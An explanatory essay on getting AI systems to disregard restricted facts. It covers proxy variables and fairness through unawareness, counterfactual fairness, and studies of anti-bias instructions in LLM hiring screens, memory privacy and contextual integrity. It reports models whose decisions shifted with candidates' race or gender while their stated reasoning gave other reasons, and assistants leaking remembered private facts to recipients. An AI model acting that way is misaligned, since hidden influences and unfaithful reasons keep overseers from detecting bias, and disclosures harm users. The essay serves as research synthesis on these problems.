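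Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it, much as the theory of ironic processes describes in people. They didn't test this directly, and the phrase "until the end" may also have mattered, because it draws the model's attention to where the reasoning has to finish. They got better results by having the model first outline the steps in general terms, such as "calculate the ratio", then write the reasoning from the outline. This reduced repetition to 30.3 and influence to 33.3, even though the model still had access to the answer.

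The most direct comparison between instructions to hide a fact and instructions not to use it comes from Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*. They put a password in the system prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B, and asked it for random numbers. They then tested how often they could tell from one list which of four passwords the model had, or that it had none:

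| Instruction about the password | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Do not reveal it | 79.2% |
| Do not let it affect the numbers | 60.0% |
| Act as if it did not exist | 50.4% |
| Warning that someone will check for leaks | 44.0% |
| Guessing | 20.0% |

Telling the model not to let the password affect the numbers reduced the signal by about a third compared with "do not reveal", and telling it to act as if there were no password reduced it by about half. Both reductions count only the signal above the 20% that guessing would achieve. They don't show how much any of the instructions achieved compared with giving no instruction, because every prompt that contained a password also contained an instruction about it.

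Still, the result suggests that the woman comparing job offers should ask for the ranking she would have received without her diagnosis, rather than just asking the assistant to leave the diagnosis out of its answer. That wording may not help as much with a ranking of jobs, because a password has no bearing on a list of random numbers, whereas an illness can seem like a good reason to avoid a job with a lot of travel.

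## Why removing a trait does not remove its influence

If the woman's diagnosis were deleted from her assistant's notes, the notes would still include her appointments with a neurologist and the four months she once took off work. Other facts like these can reveal a trait and let it influence a decision. Employers and lenders face the same problem when they leave race or sex out of the information they use, a policy known as fairness through unawareness.

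Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define the policy formally. Let *A* be a protected trait, such as race, and let *X* be everything else the organisation knows about a person. The policy only requires that the prediction depends on *X* alone:

$$\hat{Y} = f(X)$$

Any *f* is allowed, including one that relies on proxies, which are permitted facts that correlate with the trait. When the permitted facts reveal the trait, they form a redundant encoding of it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a gay man's Facebook profile. Deleting his sex and his stated interest in men almost certainly wouldn't hide his sexuality, because researchers in an earlier study could predict it from the preferences of his male friends. Dwork and colleagues also considered letting people choose which attributes an online service may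 take into account, as the woman wants to do with her illness. They warned that neither the user nor the company might know which other data encode the attribute.

### A neighbourhood that stands in for a group

Suppose a foundation fits a simple statistical model to the scores its assessors gave past applicants. Half the applicants were in group A, and the assessors took 10 points off each of their scores, even though group A was as good as the rest. In group A, 90% of applicants lived in the north of the city, while 90% of the others lived in the south. The assessors ignored where applicants lived.

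If the foundation includes group membership in the data, the model learns a 10-point penalty for group A and no penalty for either neighbourhood. If it leaves group membership out, the model can only compare north with south. Northerners lost 9 points on average, because nine in ten of them belong to group A, and southerners lost 1. The model therefore gives the north a penalty of 8 points. The gap between the groups is then

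$$0.9 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 8 = 6.4$$

So 6.4 of the original 10 points remain. The model also now takes 8 points from the few northerners outside group A, compared with southerners, and no longer penalizes the few southerners in group A.

With two groups of equal size, the share of the gap that remains after the trait is removed is (2*m* − 1)², where *m* is how often the neighbourhood matches the group. That share would be 16% if they match 70% of the time, and 96% if they match 99% of the time.

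The model could also use each applicant's school, which also matches the group 90% of the time. If school and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, the model gives each proxy a penalty of about 4.9 points, and the gap grows to 7.8. If the foundation then deletes the neighbourhood, the gap falls only to 6.4, because the school's penalty rises to 8 points.

These proxies do harm only because the past scores were biased. Nothing in fair scores would lead the model to penalise the north, however well living there predicted group membership. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied this combination in seven datasets by strengthening the proxies and changing some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones. They found that the combination could be far more damaging than having too few members of the group in the data.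 They measured the proxies' combined strength by how often a classifier using all the permitted data would rank a random member of the group above a random non-member. On that measure, the foundation's neighbourhood data would reach 0.90, or 0.97 with the school added.

### How a language model uses a proxy

A language model's weights stay the same when a trait is deleted from its prompt, so the neighbourhood doesn't acquire a new 8-point penalty through refitting. But if the model learned in training to associate the north with group A, and group A with lower scores, it can infer the group from the address. Suppose it reduces each score by 10 points times the probability that the applicant belongs to group A. Northerners lose 9 points and southerners lose 1, which produces the same average gap of 6.4 points between the groups. If it instead assumes that every northerner belongs to group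 A and no southerner does, the gap is 8 points.

Ordinary writing contains many clues to the writer's traits, which is why anonymised text can still reveal them. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites a 2024 finding that language models assign worse outcomes to speakers of African American English on the basis of their dialect alone. Sharma also cites Anthis and colleagues, who argue that general-purpose language models cannot satisfy fairness through unawareness, partly because they can infer who belongs to which group.

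This limits what disregard can achieve. If the restricted information is only the stated trait, the ignorant counterpart still has the address, so a model can match the counterpart perfectly and still give group A lower scores. An instruction can also tell a language model not to guess the trait, which would be meaningless to the foundation's statistical model. Whether language models obey has to be tested in experiments, such as those on hiring decisions.

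### When a proxy matters for its own sake

An instruction to ignore every proxy would be far too broad, because almost everything about a person correlates with some trait. A nursing licence correlates with sex, but a hospital hiring nurses needs to know whether an applicant has one. An applicant's first name also correlates with sex but has no bearing on the job. A gap in someone's work history can be both relevant to the job and a proxy, since it can mean that their skills are out of date and can also make an employer suspect illness.

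The licence should count in full, the name not at all, and the gap only in part. In the foundation's case, suppose northerners score 3 points lower, whatever their group, because long journeys leave them less time to prepare. Without the trait, the model gives northerners an 11-point penalty, made up of 3 points for the journey and 8 for the group. Keeping the neighbourhood leaves in the unwanted 8 points, but deleting it also loses the useful 3.

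The data won't always show which kind of proxy a variable is. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so living in one predicts an arrest even if the residents are no more likely than anyone else to break the law. The neighbourhood appears to matter in its own right, but its link to arrests partly reflects how heavily it is policed.

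### Why correction may require the trait

The foundation can separate the 3 points from the 8 by including group membership when fitting the model. The model then gives the north a penalty of 3 points and group A a penalty of 10, and the foundation can drop the group penalty. A gap of 2.4 points remains because more of group A lives in the north. The foundation may still object to that gap, but the assessors' bias no longer contributes to it.

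The main argument against unawareness is that nobody can correct for a trait without knowing who has it. The foundation needs the trait only while fitting the model, but in other cases the decision-maker needs it for every decision. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers.

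As an invented example, suppose each driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to the group. If a group member and a non-member both have an aggressiveness of 3, they score 4 and 3. An insurer that doesn't know their race will unfairly charge the group member more, but one that does can subtract the extra point and charge them the same.

Dwork and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a different route. The "awareness" in their title doesn't mean knowing someone's race. It refers to a measure of how similar two people are for the task in question, *d*(*x*, *y*). Their rule is that the chances of each outcome for two people, *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*), must differ by no more than the people do:

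$$D(M(x), M(y)) \leq d(x, y)$$

"Fairness Through Awareness" says that comparing people from different groups is difficult and may need human insight. It gives the example of college admissions offices that add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. An office can't do this without knowing which students belong to those groups.

The argument is weaker for language models because nobody can read a penalty off their weights and delete it, as the foundation can with the 10-point penalty in its model. A language model that has to compensate for knowing an applicant's race must guess how much to adjust, as jurors do, and may overcorrect.

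### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues propose that a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. They call this counterfactual fairness:

$$\Pr\big[\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \,\big|\, x, a\big] = \Pr\big[\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \,\big|\, x, a\big]$$

The left side is the probability of a decision *y* for a person with trait *a* and other characteristics *x*. The right side is the probability for the same person if their trait had been *a′*. *U* stands for background factors that the trait doesn't cause, such as the driver's aggressiveness.

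For the group member who scored 4 for liking red, we first use the score and their race to work out that their aggressiveness is 3. We then change their race but keep their aggressiveness the same, which lowers the score to 3, and recalculate the insurance price. An insurer that uses only the colour fails the test because the price changes, but one that also uses race can pass.

The ignorant counterpart is a different standard because it lacks the restricted fact but keeps everything the fact has caused. The woman with multiple sclerosis wants her actual job offers ranked without regard to her illness. If she had never been ill, she might have had a different career and other offers, and ranking those would not help her.

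Counterfactual fairness also requires a causal model of what the trait affects. Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a survey of 21,790 law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance-test scores. They assumed that race and sex affected all three measures. One of their fair models estimated each student's knowledge, a hidden variable, and the other used the parts of the college grades and test scores that race and sex didn't predict.

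| Model | Typical error in predicted grades |
|---|---|
| Includes race and sex | 0.873 |
| Leaves out race and sex | 0.894 |
| Fair, using unexplained parts of scores | 0.918 |
| Fair, using estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

When the researchers simulated the same students with a different race, the model that left out race and sex still changed its predictions, though less than the model that included them. The fair models look less accurate, partly because the test compares their predictions with grades that the researchers believed to be biased. The simulation also took the researchers' causal assumptions as true, so it can't confirm them. The researchers acknowledge that even experiments generally can't settle such assumptions, because infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same data. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes a related objection,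 that we must first choose which imaginary worlds to compare with the real one.

Researchers also disagree about what the definition achieves. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that meeting it amounts to little more than giving both groups the same distribution of predictions. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) states that meeting it doesn't necessarily make decisions fair between groups. They may disagree because they make different assumptions. Predictions based only on background factors will have the same distribution in both groups if those factors are unrelated to the trait, but not necessarily if the factors differ between groups.

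### Measuring what a feature reveals

Sharma proposes a test that needs no causal model. It measures proxy capacity, the extent to which a feature reveals a trait. The test finds the value of the feature, or the range of values, where members of the group are most concentrated. It flags the feature if their share there reaches a threshold:

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

Here *π* is the group's share of the population, and *B* is the factor by which the value must multiply the odds that someone belongs to the group. With *B* set to 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would rarely flag proxies for small groups.

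The test uses a feature's most revealing value because averages can hide it. In one simulation, only 1% of people had a certain value of a feature, but about 92% of those people belonged to the group. A measure of average association scored the feature 0.51, where 0.50 means no association.

But a feature can pass the test and still transmit most of a bias. Living in the north multiplies the odds of belonging to group A by 9. The foundation's neighbourhood data would therefore pass with *B* at 19, the level in Sharma's simulations, even though 64% of the gap survives. The school would pass too, although the two proxies together multiply the odds by 81 and preserve 78% of the gap. With *B* at 3, the test would flag both. Sharma leaves the choice of *B* to each organisation and acknowledges that features can pass individually and still reveal the trait together.

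Organisations usually delete a feature they identify as a proxy for a trait. Sharma proposes adjusting it instead, using a correction calculated from the person's other characteristics. The developer needs the trait to train the adjuster, but not to make decisions.

Sharma tested this on Californian census data by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. Low education was a proxy for belonging to a racial category that made up 11.7% of the population. At one setting, the adjustment reduced the group's highest concentration from 29% to 16% and kept about 77% of the accuracy that education added. The main results don't show whether the gap in predictions between racial groups narrowed, which is what matters to applicants. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

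Sharma suggests screening language models' inputs in the same way and rewriting any text that reveals a trait, for instance by changing its dialect. Nobody has extensively tested whether such rewriting preserves the meaning.

### What the law allows

US anti-discrimination law, as Sharma describes it, recognises two kinds of harm. Disparate treatment is using a protected trait to make a decision, and a model that uses a close proxy for the trait may also count. Disparate impact is when a seemingly neutral process produces disproportionate outcomes for different groups. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and allows a neutral rule that disadvantages a group only if the rule is adequately justified.

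Checking for either kind of harm usually requires data on the trait, which US lenders often lack. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US consumer finance regulator expects creditors to be fair without collecting or using applicants' race, religion or sex. Lenders therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Because those estimates are partly based on the address, lenders can't use them to properly test whether an address is a proxy for race. Sharma adds that it is still unsettled whether US developers may use the trait even to build and check a model.

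The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is in force, added *Article 4a* to the EU AI Act. The article explicitly lets companies process sensitive data, such as race or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It covers developers of high-risk systems. It also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, or that develop or use other AI systems, if the bias is likely to cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination.

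The article lets an organisation hold information but restricts how it may use it. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must strictly control access to the information, not pass it to anyone else, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A company that later changes its system may therefore have to collect the information again to recheck for bias.

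## Language models told to ignore race and gender

An employer that screens applicants with a language model can rarely hide their race and gender from it completely, because names, pronouns and colleges reveal them. But the employer can tell the model to ignore race and gender. In 2023, such instructions seemed to remove most of the bias that researchers could measure. By 2025, researchers were finding large gaps between groups despite similar instructions when the prompts were more like those used in real hiring.

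### Instructions that worked on short scenarios

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to make a job offer or grant a visa. Each scenario was about a paragraph long, and "yes" always favored the person it described. Varying the person's age, race and gender produced 9,450 prompts that stated these traits explicitly. A second set conveyed race and gender through names.

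The researchers scored each group by how much its log-odds of a "yes" differed from those of a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Without an instruction, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, but disfavoured people over 60. Race had a smaller effect when the prompt gave only a name.

Two additions to the prompt reduced discrimination more than most others. One told Claude that the law forbade it to consider protected characteristics. The other said that those characteristics had been included because of a technical quirk and asked Claude to decide as if it had seen a redacted profile, which is close to asking what a model without that information would decide. Each brought the average discrimination score down to about 0.15. A score that size would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into about 54%.

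Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether the instructions distorted Claude's decisions. With the two best wordings, the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. But the original decisions were biased, and a general shift towards "yes" wouldn't show up in a correlation. Christian and Mazor found, using scenarios adapted from the same dataset, that instructions can narrow the average gaps between groups while moving individual answers further from those the model would give without knowing race or gender.

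### Adding the details of a real vacancy

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used more than 100 real résumés from people in information technology. They changed only the name and pronouns, so that the same résumé might belong to Tamika Williams (she/her) or Todd Baker (he/him), and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

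- **Legal reminder:** it is illegal to discriminate by gender, race or pregnancy.
- **Two-way ban:** the model must discriminate neither against disadvantaged groups nor in their favour. This wording came from Tamkin and colleagues.
- **Assumption check:** the model should look for hidden assumptions, including requirements that the job doesn't really need.
- **Fairness statement:** three paragraphs on equal opportunity, with a warning that favouring candidates by race in either direction is a bias too.

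With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. These are the gaps in interview rates with and without Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black or female candidates:

| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, Meta details | Gender gap, Meta details |
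|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 points | 11.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Mistral's race gap reached 14.9 points with the assumption check alone. The gaps with Meta's text were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted its passages about diversity, which might have explained the direction of the gaps. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black and female candidates.

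When the prompt included Meta's details, asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer seemed to help, with the race gap falling to 0.2 points for Gemini and 3.8 for GPT-4o. But the gaps grew to 7.2 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o when the prompt also told the models to accept only candidates in about the top 10%.

Karvonen and Marks conclude that the details of a prompt interact unpredictably. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, since the gaps were usually larger when the models interviewed fewer people. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's details. If nearly everyone gets an interview, few candidates are close to the cutoff, so a slight preference changes few decisions. On the log-odds scale, which allows for this, Mistral's race gap grew a little under threefold instead of sixfold. The interview rate therefore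 doesn't explain the whole increase, and it can't explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, whose small gap with the simple prompt ran in the opposite direction.

When an employer has few interviews to offer, a small gap in percentage points can make a large difference to a candidate's chances. With the top-10% rule and the assumption check, GPT-4o selected 12.6% of the Black candidates for interviews and 6.3% of the White ones, so the same résumé was twice as likely to be selected under a Black name.

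### Did the instructions cause the gaps?

Every prompt in Karvonen and Marks's experiment contained an anti-bias instruction. Without results from the same prompts minus the instruction, we don't know whether the instructions created the gaps, reduced them or made no difference. So we can't conclude that the models overcorrected, even though they favoured the groups that usually suffer discrimination. Nor can we calculate what share of the influence of race and gender the instructions removed.

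Comparing the four instructions doesn't settle whether the models were overcorrecting either. If they were, the two instructions that forbid favouring disadvantaged groups should have produced the smallest gaps. One of these, the two-way ban, held Mistral's race gap to about 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 for the other three. But Gemini's gap was about 11 points with each of those two instructions, and only 5 or 6 with the others.

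Models can also favour these groups without any instruction, as Claude 2.0 did. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models, without any anti-bias instruction, on 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured the White names by 2.1 percentage points. The 13 later models either showed no significant difference or favoured the Black names, by up to 3.0 points.

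Training therefore seems enough to produce a preference in this direction. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the people who rated the model's answers may have had such preferences themselves, or that the model may have generalized too far from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. The second explanation would be a kind of overcorrection, but it would have happened before anyone wrote the hiring prompt, so rewording the instruction might not undo it.

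An instruction can still reverse a bias in a particular case. In one of Christian and Mazor's scenarios, about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 log-odds. When they asked it to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race or gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95. They chose this scenario as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such reversals are.

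### Race inferred from a college

Removing names from résumés doesn't hide race if the model can infer it from something else. Karvonen and Marks tested this by removing the names and adding a line to each résumé that listed the candidate as a member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The researchers chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities.

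When the prompt included Meta's details and the anti-bias instructions, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured the candidates from historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. The other two models in this test favoured them by 2.3 and 2.6 points. The college line therefore acted as a proxy for race, though it may also have conveyed prestige or academic focus.

A recruiter may properly consider where somebody studied, but the instructions ruled out the influence of race, however the model learned of it.

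### Reasons that never mention race

A manager reading the models' reasoning would not have noticed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for words related to race and gender and had GPT-4o review it. They found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They also looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which reasons at length before it answers, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, and its reasoning never mentioned this.

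One of these résumés described a long career in military IT. Claude recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, on the grounds that the "core IT skills are transferable," but rejected Todd Baker for a "lack of modern tech company experience." Either reason would look sensible on its own. A single reversal could come from ordinary variation in borderline decisions, but chance doesn't explain a consistent gap across many résumés. As with forecasts that draw on knowledge the model was told to ignore, race and gender can affect the answer without appearing in the stated reasoning.

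*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's résumés, looking for influences that the models rarely gave as reasons. It found such a preference for women in five models and for Black-sounding names in five, mostly of about 3 to 5 points. Grok 4.1 Fast, however, often commented on candidates' backgrounds, mentioning one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes added that such details were irrelevant, but a model can write that and still be influenced by them.

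### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy changes the model's activations instead of its instructions, so that they no longer distinguish the groups in the usual way. The method, affine concept editing, has four steps at each layer of the model:

1. Run the model on short texts about Black and White people, taken from Tamkin and colleagues' dataset, and average the activations for each group.
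2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which the groups differ. Divide each number by how much it normally varies, then scale the direction to length 1.
3. Find where each group's average falls along this direction, and calculate the midpoint.
4. While the model processes a résumé, move every activation to that midpoint along the direction, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

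The researchers repeat this for gender. For a single direction, the last step is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

where *v* is the activation, *u* is the direction and *b* is the midpoint. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the groups differ only in the first, where one group averages 6 and the other 2. The midpoint is 4, so activations of (7, 3) and (1, 3) both become (4, 3). The second number, which might represent years of experience, stays at 3.

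Setting the first number to 0 would be simpler, but in early trials it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because 0 was far from the values they normally compute.

The edit requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks tried it only on the four open models. The table shows the race gaps with Meta's details, along with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

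| Model | Race gap, instruction only | Race gap, instruction and edit | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 points | −0.6 points | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% |

After the edit, the average gap across the four instructions was usually under 1 point and always below 2.5 in all the tests, but the gap for a single instruction could be larger. With Meta's details and the assumption check, for instance, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

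The edit also removed most of the gaps between colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction using texts that did not mention these colleges. This is their best evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to a college's prestige. For Gemma-3 12B, the edit overcorrected slightly, turning a 7.6-point advantage for the historically Black colleges into a 2.1-point disadvantage.

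Equal interview rates don't prove that a model has disregarded race. Given General Motors' details, the top-10% rule and the fairness statement, Gemma-3 12B interviewed 51% of White candidates and 60% of Black ones. After the edit, it interviewed 80% of both. Removing a preference between the two groups wouldn't by itself raise both rates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. To check that, we would need the model's interview rate for résumés with no sign of race or gender.

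### Dialect

A model that favours Black names may still judge people harshly for the way they write. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models tweets in African American English and Standard American English. The models associated writers of African American English with more negative traits, such as laziness, even though nobody had mentioned race. Larger models and models trained on human feedback were no better, and sometimes worse. The bias also appeared when the researchers asked the models about employment and crime.

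*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 2,019 pairs of tweets. Each pair expressed the same thing in both dialects, and three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models generally gave the Standard English tweets better ratings, and the differences tended to grow when the models saw both tweets together. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference grew by about half on average. This matters for employers, who usually compare applicants when choosing between them.

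Asking for fair and unbiased ratings reduced the differences in the side-by-side test and for several traits when the models saw one tweet at a time, but the results varied between runs and wordings. The study measured ratings of tweets, not hiring decisions. Ratings of some traits, such as articulateness, may also reflect how closely a tweet follows standard grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides some evidence of a more general preference for Standard English. In that study, six models all assigned a higher probability to continuations in Standard English than to those in African American English, even after a passage in African American English.

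An instruction to ignore race may have no effect on a model's preference for one dialect over another if the model is reacting to the grammar and not to an inferred race. An employer who wants to prevent this preference would probably have to mention dialect in the instruction.

### Other decisions and newer models

The direction of a bias can depend on the decision the model is making. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the difference came from descriptions the researchers added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They retested four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, using the same descriptions for men and women. A male name, title and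 pronouns still raised the estimates in three of the four.

The researchers also asked the models to act as a senior recruiter with training in fairness. The salary gap shrank in some models and grew in others, but the male versions still had the higher average salary in all five.

The most recent models show little racial bias in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or ranked job, loan and medical care applicants whose names differed. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models decided whether to shortlist job applicants, their shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points. They shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, so the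 small gap can't be explained by their accepting or rejecting nearly everyone.

The models' rankings showed no significant racial bias even when the models rarely identified the comparison as a test, so recognising a test may not explain their good behaviour. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what an obvious comparison between racial groups was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They said this of only 2% of the disguised comparisons, in which the applicants also differed in quality. Being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as any racial difference the researchers measured.

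Race has almost no effect on the models' answers to prompts like these, so an instruction to ignore it would have almost nothing to remove. But the prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks's models also looked nearly unbiased until the prompts included details about a company. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't add such details or tell the models to accept only the top 10%, so their result doesn't show whether the newest models would remain nearly unbiased under those conditions.

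## Information that may be used for one task but not another

An employer should ignore an applicant's race in every hiring decision, so one instruction is enough, but an assistant with a lasting memory needs rules that vary by task. If the woman with multiple sclerosis asks for a week of meals she can cook when she is exhausted, the assistant should take her illness into account. If she asks for a cover letter, it should leave the illness out. An instruction to ignore her illness altogether would make the meal plan less useful, but without any instruction the assistant might let the illness influence the letter. She needs a restriction on use, a rule that lets the assistant keep a fact but limits which tasks the fact may influence.

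### Contextual integrity

Most research on this problem starts from a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. On her account, privacy doesn't mean secrecy. It means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. To judge a flow of information, we look at who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Here are two flows of the same diagnosis:

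| Parameter | Asking for help with medication | A cover letter that mentions the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | Her assistant |
| Recipient | Her assistant | An employer |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
| Terms of transfer | For advice about her medication | None that she agreed to |

The fact is equally sensitive in both columns, but the letter is a violation because the recipient and the terms have changed. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an assistant draws on a user's request for health advice when drafting an email to a colleague. The user may have turned on the memory feature and told the assistant everything willingly, so collecting the information was not the problem.

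The theory is less helpful with the woman's job offers. She told the assistant about her illness, and only she will read the ranking, so nobody learns anything they shouldn't. But the assistant may still have ranked the travelling job last because of her illness. We could say that the terms of transfer allowed the assistant to use the diagnosis only for medical questions. Using it to rank the jobs would then be a violation, but the theory wouldn't help us detect it, because there is no improper message to find.

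To cover silent influence, we need to add to the theory a list of the decisions each fact may affect, as well as the people who may receive it. For each decision the fact may not affect, we also need to add a comparison with the ignorant counterpart.

KC and colleagues also argue that information can cause harm without being disclosed. In their hypothetical case, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to declare the old diagnosis to insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, which lead the insurer's software to rate the applicant as a higher risk.

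### How often assistants reveal remembered facts

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reveal remembered facts only where those facts are appropriate. They generated 10 fictional people with about 147 facts each, about subjects such as money, health and legal trouble. Each person had about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, the model received all the facts about that person and wrote a message to the recipient.

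GPT-5 labelled which facts each task needed, judging every pairing of fact and task ten times in each of three roles, from a privacy "fundamentalist" to someone unconcerned about privacy. The researchers used only the pairings whose labels all agreed. The average task had about 7 facts to share, 84 to withhold and 56 that were excluded. This limits the test to fairly clear violations, but leaves out the cases where a rule would be hardest to write. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that the missing labels make the results difficult to reproduce.

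Some violations were blatant, such as a message to a landlord that mentioned the suspension of the tenant's nursing licence and a loan application that described the applicant's weight loss. More often, models kept to the relevant subject but shared too much detail. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of those it didn't.

The main score is the share of a person's facts that a model reveals at least once where it shouldn't, over all the tasks and five attempts at each. It ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. These figures are much higher than the chance that any one message reveals a particular fact. If that chance is *p*, the chance of at least one leak in *n* messages is

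$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each message independently has a 1% chance of disclosing information it shouldn't, the chance of at least one disclosure reaches 33% after 40 messages. GPT-5's score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks with one attempt at each, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each. The 9.6% is closer to what a user would experience, since people rarely ask for the same letter five times. But a disclosure can't be undone, so a small error rate matters more for an assistant that writes messages every day.

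Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that models trade privacy against usefulness. GPT-4o leaked least, but it also shared only 44% of the facts needed for its tasks, and telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced both its leaks and its sharing of necessary facts. The trade-off isn't strict, though. GPT-5 leaked less than four of the other seven models while sharing more of the necessary facts, and letting a Qwen model reason before answering reduced its leaks with almost no loss of usefulness.

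More recent results are no better. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems on 729 writing tasks. The model revealed at least one inappropriate detail in 58% to 72% of the tasks. Only 23% to 31% of its messages were both helpful and free of leaks, compared with 33% when it had no memory. Filtering one system's memories before they reached the model cut the share of tasks with leaks from 58% to 32%, but made its messages slightly less helpful.

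### Agents that operate a computer

Some assistants now work directly in a user's calendar, messages and to-do lists, where they come across facts that nobody chose to give them. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, built a test for these agents called AgentCIBench. It has 117 scenarios, each with a request, a recipient, items that the agent must share and items that it must not. The scenarios target three kinds of mistake, each of which corresponds to one of Nissenbaum's parameters:

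- **Type of information:** the agent includes a private item because it appears next to the one it needs.
- **Terms of transfer:** the agent responds to a vague request, such as "send the open tabs", by sending everything.
- **Recipient:** the agent sends a colleague something suitable only for the family.

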